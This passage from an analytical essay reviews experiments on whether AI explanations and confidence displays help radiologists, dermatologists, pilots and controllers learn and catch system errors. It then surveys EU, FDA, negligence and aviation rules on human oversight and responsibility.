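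The descriptions are more worrying, because people who had seen wrong explanations scored 7.8 points lower on them than people who had seen only answers. The difference was significant after correction. The people who had seen wrong explanations scored no better than those who had worked without AI, although they were better at naming the styles. Spitzer and colleagues compare this to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading people's body language.

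A radiologist in this position could have a good record, but if a review board asked why she had called a nodule malignant, she might sincerely give a false reason. She would also look for the wrong feature when checking whether the system had made a mistake.

### Why the false reason survives

Suppose a system reads 100 scans and gets 90 right and 10 wrong, and that it gives a false reason for 20 of the right answers. If every patient has a biopsy, the results will expose the 10 wrong answers but none of the 20 false reasons, because a biopsy tests only the answer. The results may even make the false reasons more believable. For example, if the system answers "malignant" and gives a smooth edge as the reason, and the biopsy finds cancer, the edge will seem to have been a good clue.

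People without biopsy results have even less cause for doubt, because they have no reason to question an explanation when the answer matches their own impression. In the architecture experiment, participants who got wrong explanations rated their trust in AI at 47%, almost the same as the 49% among those who got correct ones. Throughout the assisted part, any participant could have checked the explanations by opening the descriptions of the styles with one click.

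Experience may accidentally protect doctors from some false explanations, because a radiologist who already agrees with the system may hardly read its explanation. A trainee who has no answer of her own has more reason to read the explanation and less knowledge to judge it. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, an editorial about medical students, calls the danger of convincing misinformation a "plausibility trap".

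People can also learn false reasons from a faithful explanation. For example, a student who sees an accurate heatmap highlight a chest drain might learn to look for drains. Requiring explanations to describe the model accurately would therefore not prevent such mistakes.

### Marking doubt instead of giving reasons

The radiology paper concludes that explanations reduce false learning. The architecture experiment seems to contradict this, but the radiologists saw a confidence heatmap that gave no reasons, so they could not learn a false reason from it. The architecture explanations made claims about buildings, which people could learn whether or not they were true.

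Marking uncertain advice can protect people only if the system's uncertainty is high when its advice is wrong, which is unlikely for the kind of bias Vicente and Matute studied. They note that a model can acquire a bias from historical records in which doctors consistently misdiagnosed patients with certain features. Nothing in those records would raise the model's uncertainty about those patients. Comparing five separately trained networks might not help either, because all five would have learned from the same records and would probably agree.

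A system's confidence in its answer is also of little use when the answer is right but the explanation is wrong. If a building really is Art Nouveau, the system should be confident in that answer, even when the reason it gives is incorrect. Users need a measure of doubt about the explanation itself, and Spitzer and colleagues suggest that developers work on systems that warn people when an explanation may be incorrect.

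Showing the AI's confidence may not improve learning much in general, either. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* reports Cabitza and Vicente's experiment with medical students, in which those who had practised with AI advice and its confidence later diagnosed 65.5% of cases correctly on their own, compared with 65.3% for those who had practised with advice alone. The researchers assigned students to groups by month of birth instead of at random, but a difference that small gives no sign of a benefit.

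A reason might still protect people if it is easy to check. If the AI in the cell experiments had written "positive, because 40% of the cells are dark", anyone who remembered the rule would have seen the contradiction. But the architecture explanations were almost as easy to check, and many participants evidently did not check them, or did not trust the description over the AI. As with the asthma rule, readers are most likely to use a reason to spot a mistake when they already know the subject, so reasons protect learners least.

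### What doctors and pilots find out afterwards

Feedback might help people notice where a system is wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed earlier experiments to find when people with AI outperform both the AI alone and people alone. They tended to do so when they received explanations with feedback, and tended not to when they received explanations without it. The comparison is between different experiments, so something other than feedback may explain the difference. It also covers only performance with the AI present.

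Even feedback on every case may change which mistakes people make without much reducing their number. In Cabitza and Vicente's experiment, students who had received such feedback later worked alone. They got 56% of the cases with the hidden criterion right, compared with 48% for students who had received plain advice. But on cases that followed the criteria they already knew, they scored 74%, compared with 78%. Their overall accuracy was 66.3%, only one point higher.

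Most doctors get much less feedback than that, and what they get depends on their own decisions. If a radiologist accepts a false "malignant", the biopsy will probably reveal the error within weeks. But nobody takes a biopsy after she accepts a false "benign", and the cancer may appear years later at another hospital. She would therefore be more likely to unlearn a bias towards false alarms than the more dangerous bias towards missed cancers. Doctors who choose treatments face the problem in Vinas and colleagues' experiments, because they see how a treated patient does but not how she would have done without treatment.

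Pilots know immediately when a landing is rough, but they seldom find out whether advice to divert was right. If software recommends another airport because of a storm and the aircraft lands there safely, the advice seems correct, even though the original airport might have been just as safe. Fast feedback can also mislead pilots, as the stall warning did on Air France Flight 447.

People can give up false beliefs once someone identifies them. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* describes an experiment by Corbett and Tangen with 375 people who held strong misconceptions about psychology. At first, a personalised conversation with an AI weakened these beliefs more than a textbook correction did. Two months later, both groups still held them less strongly than people who had chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. But the researchers already knew which beliefs were false. A hospital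 would first have to find the false reasons its doctors had learned, and biopsy results alone would not reveal them. It could ask trainees to explain their readings to a senior colleague, who might notice that a correct diagnosis rested on the wrong feature, unless that colleague had learned the same false reason from the same system.

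## Whether explanations help doctors and pilots catch errors

A radiologist who has learned from a system, correctly or not, still has to judge each new scan with its advice on her screen. Suppose the system reads 1,000 scans and gets 900 right, and she reviews every answer. She corrects 40% of its errors, which fixes 40 reports, but overrules 5% of its correct answers, which spoils 45. That leaves 895 correct reports, five fewer than if she had accepted every answer without review.

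Let *a* be the share of answers the system gets right, *c* the share of its errors that she corrects, and *s* the share of its correct answers that she spoils. Her review reduces the number of mistakes if she fixes more reports than she breaks:

*c*(1 − *a*) > *s* × *a*, which is the same as *c*/*s* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

If she always spoils 5% of the correct answers, the share of errors she must correct to break even rises steeply with the system's accuracy:

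| System's accuracy | Break-even ratio of *c* to *s* | Errors she must correct |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 20% |
| 90% | 9 | 45% |
| 95% | 19 | 95% |
| 99% | 99 | impossible |

If a system is 99% accurate, a radiologist who catches every error will improve overall accuracy only if she wrongly changes fewer than about one in 100 correct answers. That limit makes sense only if all mistakes are equally bad, which they seldom are. If she corrected 40 missed cancers and wrongly changed 45 correct answers, leading only to unnecessary follow-up scans, her review would be well worth having.

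An explanation could help a doctor correct more of a model's errors, or it could stop her from overruling the model when it is right. Patients benefit either way, but only the first makes her better at recognising bad advice. People who hold her responsible for following bad advice assume she can recognise it.

### A small average effect

In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (XAI is short for explainable AI), Haag (2026) pooled 33 experiments from 27 articles, all of which had people choose between fixed answers. People who got advice with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than those who got no help, but only 0.09 better than those who got the advice alone (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 is less than one percentage point.

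Even this estimate may be too high. The effect was 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero, in the studies with a low risk of bias and 0.28 in those with a high risk. When Haag left out the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07 and the confidence interval included zero.

The type of explanation made no clear difference. The effect was 0.11 for displays that show which features mattered, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Haag suggests that the effect depends on how well an explanation fits the task. This is plausible, but the meta-analysis did not test it. It also could not test whether the system's accuracy or the correctness of its explanations mattered, because too few studies reported these measures or the values varied too little.

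An average effect near zero could mean that explanations do nothing, or that they make people follow more advice, both good and bad, so that the benefit of following good advice roughly cancels the harm of following bad advice. To tell which, researchers have to report separately what people do when the system is right and when it is wrong.

### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

The results in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) are among the most favorable to explanations. In the first experiment, 48 workers at a Siemens factory each checked 200 pictures of circuit boards for defects. In the second, 113 radiologists in the United States each looked for lung lesions (abnormal spots) on 50 chest X-rays. Everyone saw a score from an AI system, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap.

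The published detection rates imply that the AI alone was right on 195 of the 200 boards and 45 of the 50 X-rays. The last column of the table uses these figures to calculate how many of 1,000 cases people would get right. The AI alone would get 975 boards or 900 X-rays right.

| Participants | Wrong advice overruled | Right advice followed | Correct per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, score only | 86.4% | 93.5% | 933 |
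| Workers, score and heatmap | 96.9% | 98.6% | 986 |
| Radiologists, score only | 57.7% | 72.4% | 709 |
| Radiologists, score and heatmap | 50.8% | 82.1% | 790 |

In the factory, the workers with heatmaps were better at both, and they outperformed the AI. They took no longer than the others, about five seconds per board.

The radiologists with heatmaps did better overall because they followed more of the system's good advice. They overruled slightly less of its bad advice, but each radiologist saw only five wrong answers, so they overruled only about a third of an answer fewer per person, which may be due to chance. The experiment provides no evidence that heatmaps helped radiologists catch the system's mistakes.

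The radiologists would have scored higher on simple accuracy by accepting every AI answer, but they would have missed more lesions. They found about 90% of the lesions with or without heatmaps, while the AI alone found 71%. They also raised more false alarms. On the 43 clear X-rays, the AI raised 3, while the radiologists raised about 14 without heatmaps and 10 with them, judging by the published rates. For each additional lesion they found, they therefore raised about eight extra false alarms without heatmaps and five with them. Senoner and colleagues consider a missed lesion more serious than an unnecessary CT scan, so the radiologists' review was probably worthwhile, especially with heatmaps.

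The factory workers had an advantage over radiologists because the screen showed a picture of a faultless board next to the one they were checking. The heatmap marked places where the board being checked seemed to differ from a good one, and a worker could look at the marked spot in both pictures to see whether a component was missing. A radiologist has no picture of the same patient's chest without the disease, unless there is an earlier scan.

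Senoner and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment in which explanations raised accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points. Its participants had seen a deliberately biased system as well as a normal one, which may have made them trust the good explanations less. If so, the gains in the newer experiments were larger partly because the participants had no such reason to be suspicious. Doctors who have caught a system making the same mistake several times will have one.

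### Two melanoma studies

Skin cancer researchers tested explanations that resemble a dermatologist's own reasons. Their system distinguishes melanoma from harmless moles. Unlike an ordinary heatmap, its explanations label features that dermatologists already look for, such as thick branched lines, and outline where the system found them.

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), Chanda, Hauser and colleagues had clinicians diagnose images first alone, then with the system's diagnosis, and finally with both its diagnosis and its explanation. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles identified correctly, rose from 66.2% to 72.3% when clinicians saw the system's diagnosis. It was 73.2% when they also saw the explanation, a further increase that was not statistically significant.

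The explanations had a clearer effect on how the clinicians felt. Their confidence in their own diagnoses rose by about 12% and their trust in the system's by about 18%. They also agreed with the system slightly more often. When it was wrong, they agreed with it in 63% of cases without explanations and 67.9% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The system also showed the clinicians which diagnoses were uncertain, but they trusted these just as much as the confident ones.

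A second study had a better result. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, eight of them melanomas, first with only the system's diagnosis and then with its explanations too. Their balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. The gain was less than half an image per person, but it was statistically significant. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

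Chanda and colleagues give several possible reasons for the difference between the studies. The newer system was more accurate, and it showed only the explanation it was most confident in, while the older one listed every feature it detected, including doubtful ones. In the earlier study, clinicians had to rate their confidence and trust for every image, which may have distracted them.

In both studies, the clinicians saw the explanations when they looked at the same images again, so the second look may account for part of any gain. It probably isn't the main reason, because the clinicians in the 2024 study also got a second look and hardly improved. Haag's meta-analysis excludes studies in which the same people try several kinds of support, partly because of this problem.

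The newer study also tracked the dermatologists' eye movements. They looked at more points on the screen when they disagreed with the system, with or without explanations, which fits the earlier finding that people spend longer on advice that contradicts them. In the 753 cases with eye-tracking data, they disagreed with the system 109 times when they saw only its diagnosis and 95 times when they also saw the explanation. Since the system was usually right, some of the improvement may have come from agreeing with it more often.

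### Ages and doses

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked ten clinicians to estimate the age of a fetus by eye from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days without help, 15.7 days when they saw the system's estimate, and 14.3 days when they then also saw parts of earlier images that the system had treated as similar. The last improvement was not significant.

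The system's average error was only 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done best by copying it. In this study, too little reliance was a bigger problem than too much. Once the clinicians had the explanations, cases where they ignored the system when it was more accurate than they were were about twice as common as cases where they followed it when it was less accurate. However, clinicians normally work out a fetus's age from measurements and had no training in judging it by eye, so they had unusually little skill to contribute.

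The effect also varied widely between clinicians. One agreed with 49% of the system's estimates before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Some became less accurate. Neither age, experience nor attitude to AI predicted who would benefit, although those who said afterwards that the explanations had helped were usually right.

Doctors cannot always tell whether an explanation has affected them. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues gave 86 intensive care doctors descriptions of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and asked them to choose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. Seeing an AI's suggested dose changed the amount of fluid they prescribed by an average of 90 millilitres an hour, compared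 with 85 when the AI also listed the factors behind its suggestion. How useful the doctors said they found the explanations was unrelated to how closely they followed the advice.

Nobody knows the correct dose for such patients, so the experiment measured influence rather than accuracy. The result still matters for catching errors, because a doctor who can't tell whether a reason has swayed her will find it hard to guard against bad reasons. Some doctors commented that the listed factors made no physiological sense. Nagendran and colleagues point out that this creates a paradox for designers, because AI is valuable partly for finding patterns that doctors don't see, but doctors may reject an explanation because it describes such a pattern.

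The same paper describes earlier studies in which doctors got wrong advice. In one, only 10% of 50 general practitioners disagreed with a system that had misjudged a skin problem. In another, on choosing psychiatric drugs, explanations did not protect doctors from deliberately poor recommendations. A third, on chest X-rays, found that explanations made doctors who were not radiologists more accurate.

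### Pilots looking for other aircraft

*Pilots and Pixels*, a chapter of Jourdan's dissertation, separates false alarms from missed detections, which most of the medical studies combine. Many small aircraft fly under visual flight rules, which require pilots to look out for other aircraft and stay clear of them. The researchers tested software that draws a box around each aircraft it detects in the view from the cockpit. This software can mark an aircraft that is not there or miss a real one.

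Seventy-four licensed pilots, averaging about 2,300 flying hours, took part online. They watched scenes recorded in a flight simulator from the cockpit of a small Cessna, with two or three other aircraft nearby, and then reported which aircraft they had seen. Each pilot watched three scenes in random order, for a total of 222 viewings. The software's boxes were all correct in one scene, included a false alarm in another, and missed an aircraft in the third.

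Thirty-nine of the pilots saw every box in the same strong magenta. The other 35 saw fainter boxes where the system was less confident, and this was the only explanation they got. The researchers left out anything more complicated because pilots have to decide quickly. They also avoided a green-to-red scale because cockpits reserve red and amber for warnings.

After each scene, the pilots rated their mental workload from 1 to 7. The researchers then told them whether the system had made a mistake and asked them to rate their trust in it from 1 to 7.

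| What the system did | Boxes | Pilots correct | Trust | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | Plain | 87% | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| No error | Confidence shown | 91% | 5.8 | 4.5 |
| False alarm | Plain | 8% | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| False alarm | Confidence shown | 66% | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Missed aircraft | Plain | 8% | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| Missed aircraft | Confidence shown | 11% | 3.1 | 4.5 |

With plain boxes, only 3 of 39 pilots gave the right answer when the system raised a false alarm, and only 3 did when it missed an aircraft. The rest repeated the system's mistake. When the boxes showed the system's confidence, 23 of 35 pilots recognised the false alarm, but only 4 noticed the missed aircraft.

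The difference makes sense because the software can draw a faint box around a false alarm but draws nothing around an aircraft it misses. A faint box could make pilots doubt a detection, but the display gave them no reason to search an unmarked part of the sky. The colonoscopy systems have the same problem with missed growths.

Pilots lost more trust after a miss than after a false alarm, which seems reasonable when a miss could end in a collision. Those who had seen confidence levels lost less trust in both cases, even after misses, where the display had hardly helped them find the aircraft. Workload rose clearly only when pilots with the confidence display dealt with a false alarm. The extra effort may be what it takes to catch an error, since they had noticed a doubtful box and had to decide whether to believe it.

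We can use the break-even formula to estimate when these pilots would improve on the system. Those with the confidence display gave a wrong answer in 3 of the 35 scenes where the system was right. Their judgement would reduce total mistakes if the system was right in fewer than about 88% of scenes and all its errors were false alarms, but that threshold falls to 57% if all its errors were misses. These are rough figures from a small experiment, but they suggest that the threshold depends heavily on which kind of error the system makes.

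The experiment had no group that watched the scenes without boxes. Some of the aircraft that the system missed may have been hard to see anyway, so we can't tell how many pilots would have found them without the system. The pilots also only had to watch videos, whereas a pilot in the air has to fly at the same time. The researchers designed the boxes themselves, presumably with a faint one for the false alarm. A real system that reported high confidence in a mistake would have given the pilots no warning, as with the brain tumour heatmap.

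### Choosing which error to make

*Pilots and Pixels* suggests that developers could lower the confidence the software needs before it draws a box, so that it misses fewer aircraft, and rely on the confidence display to help pilots dismiss the extra false alarms. The reasoning comes from error management theory, which holds that when one kind of mistake does much more harm than another, it is better to make more of the less harmful kind.

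In the chapter, researchers trained a detector on real flight video and found that raising the required confidence from 60% to 80% removed 99% of false alarms but increased misses by 21%. Lowering it from 80% to 60% would therefore cut misses by about 17% but produce about a hundred times as many false alarms. The tradeoff looks better at lower settings. Going from 40% to 20% would increase false alarms by only about half, though it would cut misses by only about 3%.

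A pilot can check one faint box, but nobody tested what pilots do when a scene contains ten. They might stop looking at faint boxes, and then they could overlook a real aircraft with a faint box almost as easily as one with no box.

### An airport with too much traffic

Pilots sometimes have to divert to another airport in an emergency, and a system that recommends one can be wrong because it ignores something important. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) tested four versions of a planning tool with 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator, eight pilots per version. The first version only listed the nearby airports with their weather, runways and distance. The second recommended up to three of them and coloured any values that barely met or failed its criteria. The third gave no recommendations, but coloured possible problems at nearby airports throughout the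 flight so that pilots could plan before anything went wrong. The fourth did the same during normal flight and added recommendations in an emergency.

In the key scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before the pilots were due to land. The tool recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, without taking traffic into account. But every other flight to Hamburg also needed somewhere to land, and Hanover was filling up. Zhang and colleagues counted pilots as relying too much on the tool if they chose Hanover without considering the traffic.

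| Version of the tool | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| List only | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous hints | 4 of 8 |
| Continuous hints, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

The difference between the list and the recommendations was statistically significant. With such small groups, the other differences could easily be chance, so it remains uncertain whether continuous support is safer than recommendations. The tool used a hand-tuned formula, not machine learning, to rank airports, though pilots would have found it similarly hard to work out why it ranked one airport above another.

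The researchers had told all the pilots, clearly and correctly, that the tool ignored anything not shown in its table. Traffic was not in the table, yet most of the pilots who got recommendations didn't think of it. Three pilots in that group set the recommendations aside, and two of them considered traffic. They had started from the situation and asked what a good airport would need, whereas someone who starts from a recommendation such as "Hanover" tends to look for reasons against Hanover in the information on the screen.

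Hints without a recommendation could also mislead pilots. The tool marked slightly wet runways in red, including the one in Berlin, even though Berlin was a good alternative. Pilots who saw only the list mentioned the wet runway briefly or not at all. Several who saw it in red were put off even though they judged it harmless. One explained that red intuitively "doesn't look so good". The colour accurately reflected the tool's criteria, but it gave a minor fact too much weight.

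Continuous support may also have helped pilots decide faster, although the statistical evidence is weak. When a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, pilots who had used the hints to plan ahead and then got a recommendation decided about 80 seconds faster than those who got only the recommendation. Many of the pilots who had planned ahead had already chosen the recommended airport and used the recommendation to confirm it. In the interviews, 30 of the 32 pilots said the greatest benefit was having so much information in one place, which even the simplest version provided.

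### Easier work for controllers

Air traffic controllers also have to judge a system's suggestions, for example when two aircraft are on course to come too close. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) tested a system that proposes route changes, with and without a heatmap, on 11 experienced controllers and 10 students near the end of their training. Measurements of brain activity indicated that the heatmap reduced mental workload, and participants were more willing to use the system with the heatmap than without it.

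These findings are useful to anyone who wants controllers to accept such a system, but the researchers set out to study workload and acceptance, not whether controllers would notice a bad route. Lower workload could mean that the heatmap made a suggestion easier to check, or that controllers felt less need to check it. Pilots who caught false alarms reported more effort, and the clinicians in the first melanoma study trusted explained advice more without becoming significantly more accurate. A hospital or airline should therefore not take its staff's approval of a system as a sign that they can catch its errors.

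### Why the results differ

The most successful explanations directed people to something they could check. Factory workers compared a marked spot with the same spot on a good board, and pilots who saw a faint box could look for an aircraft inside it. A list of factors behind a drug dose doesn't allow this kind of check, because a doctor can confirm that the patient's blood pressure is low and still not know whether the dose is right. Experts can sometimes check the advice without an explanation. The radiologists who read brain scans with AI dismissed nearly all of its false alarms, presumably because they could see that the marked areas contained no blood.

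Results also depend on how good people are compared with the system. If the system is much better, anything that makes people agree with it more will raise their average score. Suppose an explanation persuades the radiologist who reviewed 1,000 scans to trust the system more. She now overrules only 9 of its 900 correct answers, but corrects only 30 of its 100 errors. The number of correct reports rises from 895 to 921, even though she misses ten more of the system's errors than before. The chest X-ray results look like a milder version of this.

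If an explanation makes people more likely to follow advice whether or not it is correct, it would look helpful in an experiment where the advice is mostly right and harmful in one where it is mostly wrong. The error rate that researchers choose for the system therefore partly determines whether explanations appear to work, and a result from a system that is right 90% of the time may not hold for one that is right 70%.

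Jourdan and Haag also disagree about what an explanation is. Jourdan counts a display of the system's confidence as an explanation, and that display accounts for the whole effect in the pilot experiment. In Haag's meta-analysis, some people in the comparison groups, which were supposed to get no explanation, also saw a confidence score. The large effect among pilots and the tiny average effect in the meta-analysis are therefore partly measurements of different things. People may well gain a lot from seeing when a system's confidence is low, as long as the confidence scores are reliable, and gain little more from seeing the reasons for its output.

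Most of these experiments contained too few errors to measure how well anyone catches them. A hospital would need around 100 errors to estimate, to within about 10 percentage points, what share of them one doctor corrects. Collecting that many would take 1,000 cases with known answers if the hospital's system is right 90% of the time, and 10,000 if it is right 99% of the time, which is more than the 9,000 scans a radiologist might read in a year. The hospital could collect errors faster by mixing in old cases with confirmed diagnoses and giving doctors deliberately wrong advice on them. It would have to keep this advice out of real patients' records, and doctors who knew about the test cases might check more carefully than usual.

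## What the rules require, and whether human responsibility will last

A hospital can put a radiologist in charge of a system without that kind of evidence. In medicine and aviation, the rules mostly give a qualified person the final decision and assume she can judge the system's advice. The rules differ in how much she must know about the system and in whether anyone later checks that she still has the skill.

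### Oversight in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act goes furthest in describing what a supervisor should be able to do. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The supervisor must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires a hospital that uses such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

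Hospitals do not have to meet these duties yet, because amendments in force by late July 2026 postponed them. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the date for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws is 2 August 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus* counts medical devices in this second group. Software that sorts emergency patients by urgency is on the Act's list, so the oversight rules will apply to it eight months before they apply to most software that reads scans.

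The Act is unusual in mentioning overreliance, but making people aware of it is a weak remedy. Most of the pilots who got recommendations from Zhang and colleagues' diversion tool relied on it too much despite a clear warning about its limits. A maker can comply with Article 14 by building a system that a competent person *could* oversee, and Article 26 leaves the hospital to decide who is competent. Neither article sets a share of errors that the overseer should be able to catch, or requires anyone to test the overseer again after three years of using the system.

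### Who pays for defective software

A separate EU law sets out who pays when the software itself is defective. The revised Product Liability Directive covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. The maker of a defective product is liable even if nobody was careless. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for a patient to prove the defect, the court must presume one once she shows that it is likely.

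A doctor's mistake does not reduce what the maker owes the patient. Suppose a faulty update makes the lung system miss a cancer, and the radiologist, who should have seen it, misses it too. The patient can claim the full amount from the maker, which may then try to recover part of it from the hospital.

However, a wrong answer does not necessarily make a product defective, because the directive's test is whether the product is as safe as people are entitled to expect. If a maker discloses that its system misses 4% of brain bleeds, a system that misses one may be working as described. A patient whose bleed was missed would probably have to show that the doctor or the hospital had been careless. The European Commission proposed another directive to make such claims easier where AI was involved, but withdrew it in 2025.

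### When American doctors must be able to see the reasons

In the United States, explanations help determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates decision support software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is non-binding guidance, sets out an exemption that Congress created. Software is exempt from regulation as a medical device only if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or similar signals, must work from ordinary medical information, and must support clinicians' judgement without directing it. It must also let clinicians independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

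Software can therefore avoid regulation only if doctors can review the basis for its recommendations, but doctors have no general right to review it. Any system that reads a scan is a device because it analyses an image, however well its output is explained. The FDA assesses the evidence that such a device is safe and effective, and can let a hospital use one even if no radiologist could understand how it works. In Holm's terms, American law applies something like the Explanation View to exempt software and something like the Validation View to the systems radiologists use.

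For exempt software, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested the algorithm, which patients the data came from, and where the algorithm's performance is uncertain. It also recommends that the software show the relevant facts about the individual patient and identify any missing inputs. Much of this is closer to the institutional explanation Theunissen and Browning asked for than to a heatmap.

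The FDA also treats software for time-critical decisions as a device, because it considers a clinician unlikely to have time to review the basis of urgent advice. For example, the FDA does not intend to regulate software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would regulate the same software if it predicted trouble within the next 24 hours.

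The FDA's examples of exempt software describe a clinician with "sufficient time and training" to assess the evidence behind a recommendation. That is a large assumption, since the lay people in Spillner and colleagues' experiment looked at explanations only briefly. According to the guidance, developers may in some cases need to test whether users can review the basis for a recommendation, but it does not call for evidence that doctors in busy clinics do so.

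### Negligence and the ordinary doctor

When a patient sues a doctor for negligence, the court compares the doctor's conduct with that of other competent doctors. In England, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would have supported what she did and that opinion withstands logical scrutiny. American states word their standards differently, but most require the care that a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would have given.

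Courts have few precedents for applying this to AI, according to *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026). The article also describes another of the mock trials by Bernstein and colleagues, in which a radiologist missed a lung cancer that an AI had flagged, and the patient died. In that case, 78.7% of participants sided against the radiologist. In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, says that health care providers remain the liable party in most US states when something goes wrong with an AI tool.

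A standard based on what other doctors do will change as their practice changes. If most radiologists come to use AI, a court may consider it careless to read scans without it. The standard also gives little protection against deskilling. If the whole profession slowly got worse at reading scans alone, a radiologist could miss a nodule that her predecessors would have found, and a court would have no reason to call her negligent because she would still be as good as her peers.

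### The pilot in command

The main American rule for pilots, 14 CFR 91.3, makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft and the final authority over it. In an emergency, the pilot may break other flight rules as far as the emergency requires. The international standard, in Annex 2 to the Chicago Convention, also gives the pilot in command final authority, and holds them responsible whether or not they are handling the controls.

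The AI Act's oversight articles do not apply directly to aircraft that come under EU aviation law. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing its own requirements, and its 2024 guidance sorts machine learning systems by how much authority people keep. A level 1 system informs or advises. A level 2 system works with a person as a team and may carry out some decisions under that person's supervision. A level 3 system acts largely or entirely on its own, and the guidance doesn't yet cover it. EASA expects explanations to be understandable, reliable and relevant, and to reach the pilot when they are useful. It deals separately with the more detailed explanations that engineers and accident investigators need.

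The European and international pilots' associations, ECA and IFALPA, want stricter limits. In their 2025 position paper, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, they hold that AI should only ever present options, never a fixed outcome. It should show how it selected those options and how confident it is in them, and the pilot should be able to override any automation that uses its output. The associations argue that as long as people remain accountable for decisions made with AI, they need a matching degree of control and understanding. They also warn that unclear liability could lead people to protect themselves rather than make the best decision.

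Pilots have jobs to protect, so they are not neutral about how much AI should do. But Elish made the same connection between control and blame after studying Air France 447, and it is a better principle than final authority alone, because a pilot can have the legal right to override a system without being able to tell that it is wrong.

### Rules that require practice

Aviation rules also require pilots to stay in practice. To carry passengers, an American pilot must have made three take-offs and three landings at the controls within the previous 90 days. Airline pilots take regular proficiency checks. US airlines must train them to fly by hand without reliable airspeed readings and to recover from a full stall, the two problems the crew of Air France 447 faced. The pilots' associations want training to keep developing pilots' intuition and creativity as automation increases, though these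 would be much harder to test than take-offs and landings.

Medicine has a few comparable rules. American radiologists who interpret mammograms must read at least 960 of them every 24 months. But the rule doesn't distinguish mammograms read alone from those read with AI, so a radiologist could meet it for ten years while agreeing with everything the AI marks. Doctors generally must also complete continuing education, but a course certificate is weak evidence that a doctor can still find a nodule unaided.

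A recency rule for radiologists might require a minimum number of unaided readings each year on cases with confirmed diagnoses. Regulators could copy the idea from aviation before researchers know how fast skills decline, but they would have to guess how many readings are enough.

### Reasons to expect a person in charge

The law changes slowly, which is one reason to expect human responsibility to last. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, notes that US laws limiting prescribing to licensed professionals have underpinned medicine for more than a century. In Europe, the AI Act's duty of human oversight will not cover medical devices until 2028, and companies will then have to design their products to meet it.

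Governments also continue to endorse the principle. In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He was mainly worried about AI that improves itself without human direction, so his call is only weak evidence about who will sign radiology reports in ten years.

Safety research has slowed the removal of pilots from the cockpit. Manufacturers have proposed letting one airline pilot fly alone during cruise while the other rests. A 2025 study for EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently show that this would be as safe as having two pilots at work. The pilot at the controls might fall ill or asleep, and would have no colleague to catch mistakes. A pilot who had just woken up might be slow to help in an emergency.

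These arguments for a second human rest mostly on the first one's human limitations, and they would be weaker if a machine could take over reliably. Some small aircraft already have an emergency system that can choose an airport and land without using machine learning. In December 2025, the system landed a Beechcraft King Air near Denver after the cabin lost pressure. According to the operator, the two pilots were conscious and chose to leave the system in control. They remained legally responsible for the landing.

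People also expect insurers and patients to insist that a person be accountable. At least one insurer has already done without this. Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah, has a malpractice policy that explicitly covers the AI (Medical Economics, 2026). The claim about patients has more support. Johns Hopkins researchers quoted by Bettelheim found that people consistently considered doctors more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. But this may simply reflect who has made the decisions until now.

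### Doctors who want less liability

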